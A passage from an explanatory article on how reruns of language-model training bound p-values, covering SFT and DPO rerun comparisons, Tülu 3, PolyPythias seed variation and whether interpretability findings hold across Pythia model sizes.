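2. Two models can't both be the odd one out. Suppose A and C both were, and take any third model, G. Because A is the odd one out, A is further from G than C is. Because C is the odd one out, C is further from G than A is. These statements contradict each other.
3. At most one of the k + 1 models can therefore be the odd one out, so their equal chances add up to at most 1, and each chance is at most 1/(k + 1).

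With four reruns, the limit is 1/5. If chance always made exactly one of the five models an outlier, it would be the base one time in five, whether the outlier was 0.06 or 0.6 away from the rest. Counting the six distances between the reruns doesn't lower the limit, because they all come from the same four reruns. If a researcher looks at only one of the four distances from the base, the limit is 1/4.

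This has the same form as the minimum permutation p-value, with reruns in place of shuffles. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns, all outside the band. The team's 20 SFT reruns give a p-value of at most 1/21, or 0.048. This calculation assumes that the base model counts as one more run, although every run starts from it. Chen and colleagues present that assumption as a modelling choice.

Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. Eight runs can be split into four labelled SFT and four labelled DPO in 70 ways, and only two of those splits put every run in one group further from the base than every run in the other. If the recipes make no difference, the complete separation of four SFT runs from four DPO runs therefore has a probability of at most 2/70, or 0.029.

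### Reruns at large model sizes

Chen and colleagues could run 20 repeats because each took only 29 training steps on a small model. They also examined Tülu 3, a public series of models made by training Llama-3.1-8B with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The SFT stage moved the graph by 0.33 and the DPO stage by 0.20, but each stage has only one public model. The only available reference is a pair of reinforcement-learning runs that also differ in algorithm, and with two reference runs the p-value can't be lower than 1/3. The team estimated that repeating the DPO stage two or three times would take more computing time than their whole project, which used about 35 GPU-hours.

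Repeating a full pretraining run costs far more. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues added nine new runs to the original for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and released them. They stopped at 410 million because of the cost. Another team trained ten versions of Llama-2-7B with different seeds but hasn't released them.

If size made no difference, the scores from ten runs at each of two sizes would separate completely about 1 time in 92,000. With ten runs of the small model and one of the large, the large model's score would fall outside the small model's range by chance 2 times in 11, so extra runs of the small model can't make up for a single run of the large one. Single runs at a series of sizes can provide evidence of a trend, since five sizes would fall in the predicted order by chance only 1 time in 120, but they can't show that any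 particular step between two sizes is larger than the variation between runs.

Variation between runs can change with model size. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in training loss and unusual final accuracy, while van der Wal and colleagues found no such outliers at the smaller sizes. A band of variation estimated from runs at 14 million parameters would not have reflected these outliers. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used the nine new 14-million-parameter runs to check findings about attention heads that came mainly from single models with 14 and 410 million parameters. Those runs show how much the findings vary at 14 million parameters, but not at 410 million.

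Differences between training runs of the same model size can be large enough to look like effects of scale. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a temporary dip below chance accuracy during training in nine 160-million-parameter runs. The dip appeared in all nine, but accuracy at the lowest point was 14.7% in one run and 36.3% in another. With only one run per size, two sizes could easily differ by 20 percentage points from this variation alone.

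Reruns also strengthen Trott's evidence that attention to the previous token appears slightly earlier and grows more steeply in larger Pythia models. Chance differences in training are unlikely to explain the trend, because the timing was very consistent between runs of the same size, although the location of the relevant heads varied more. However, reruns can't correct a bias shared by every run of a given size, such as the bias from larger models having more heads.
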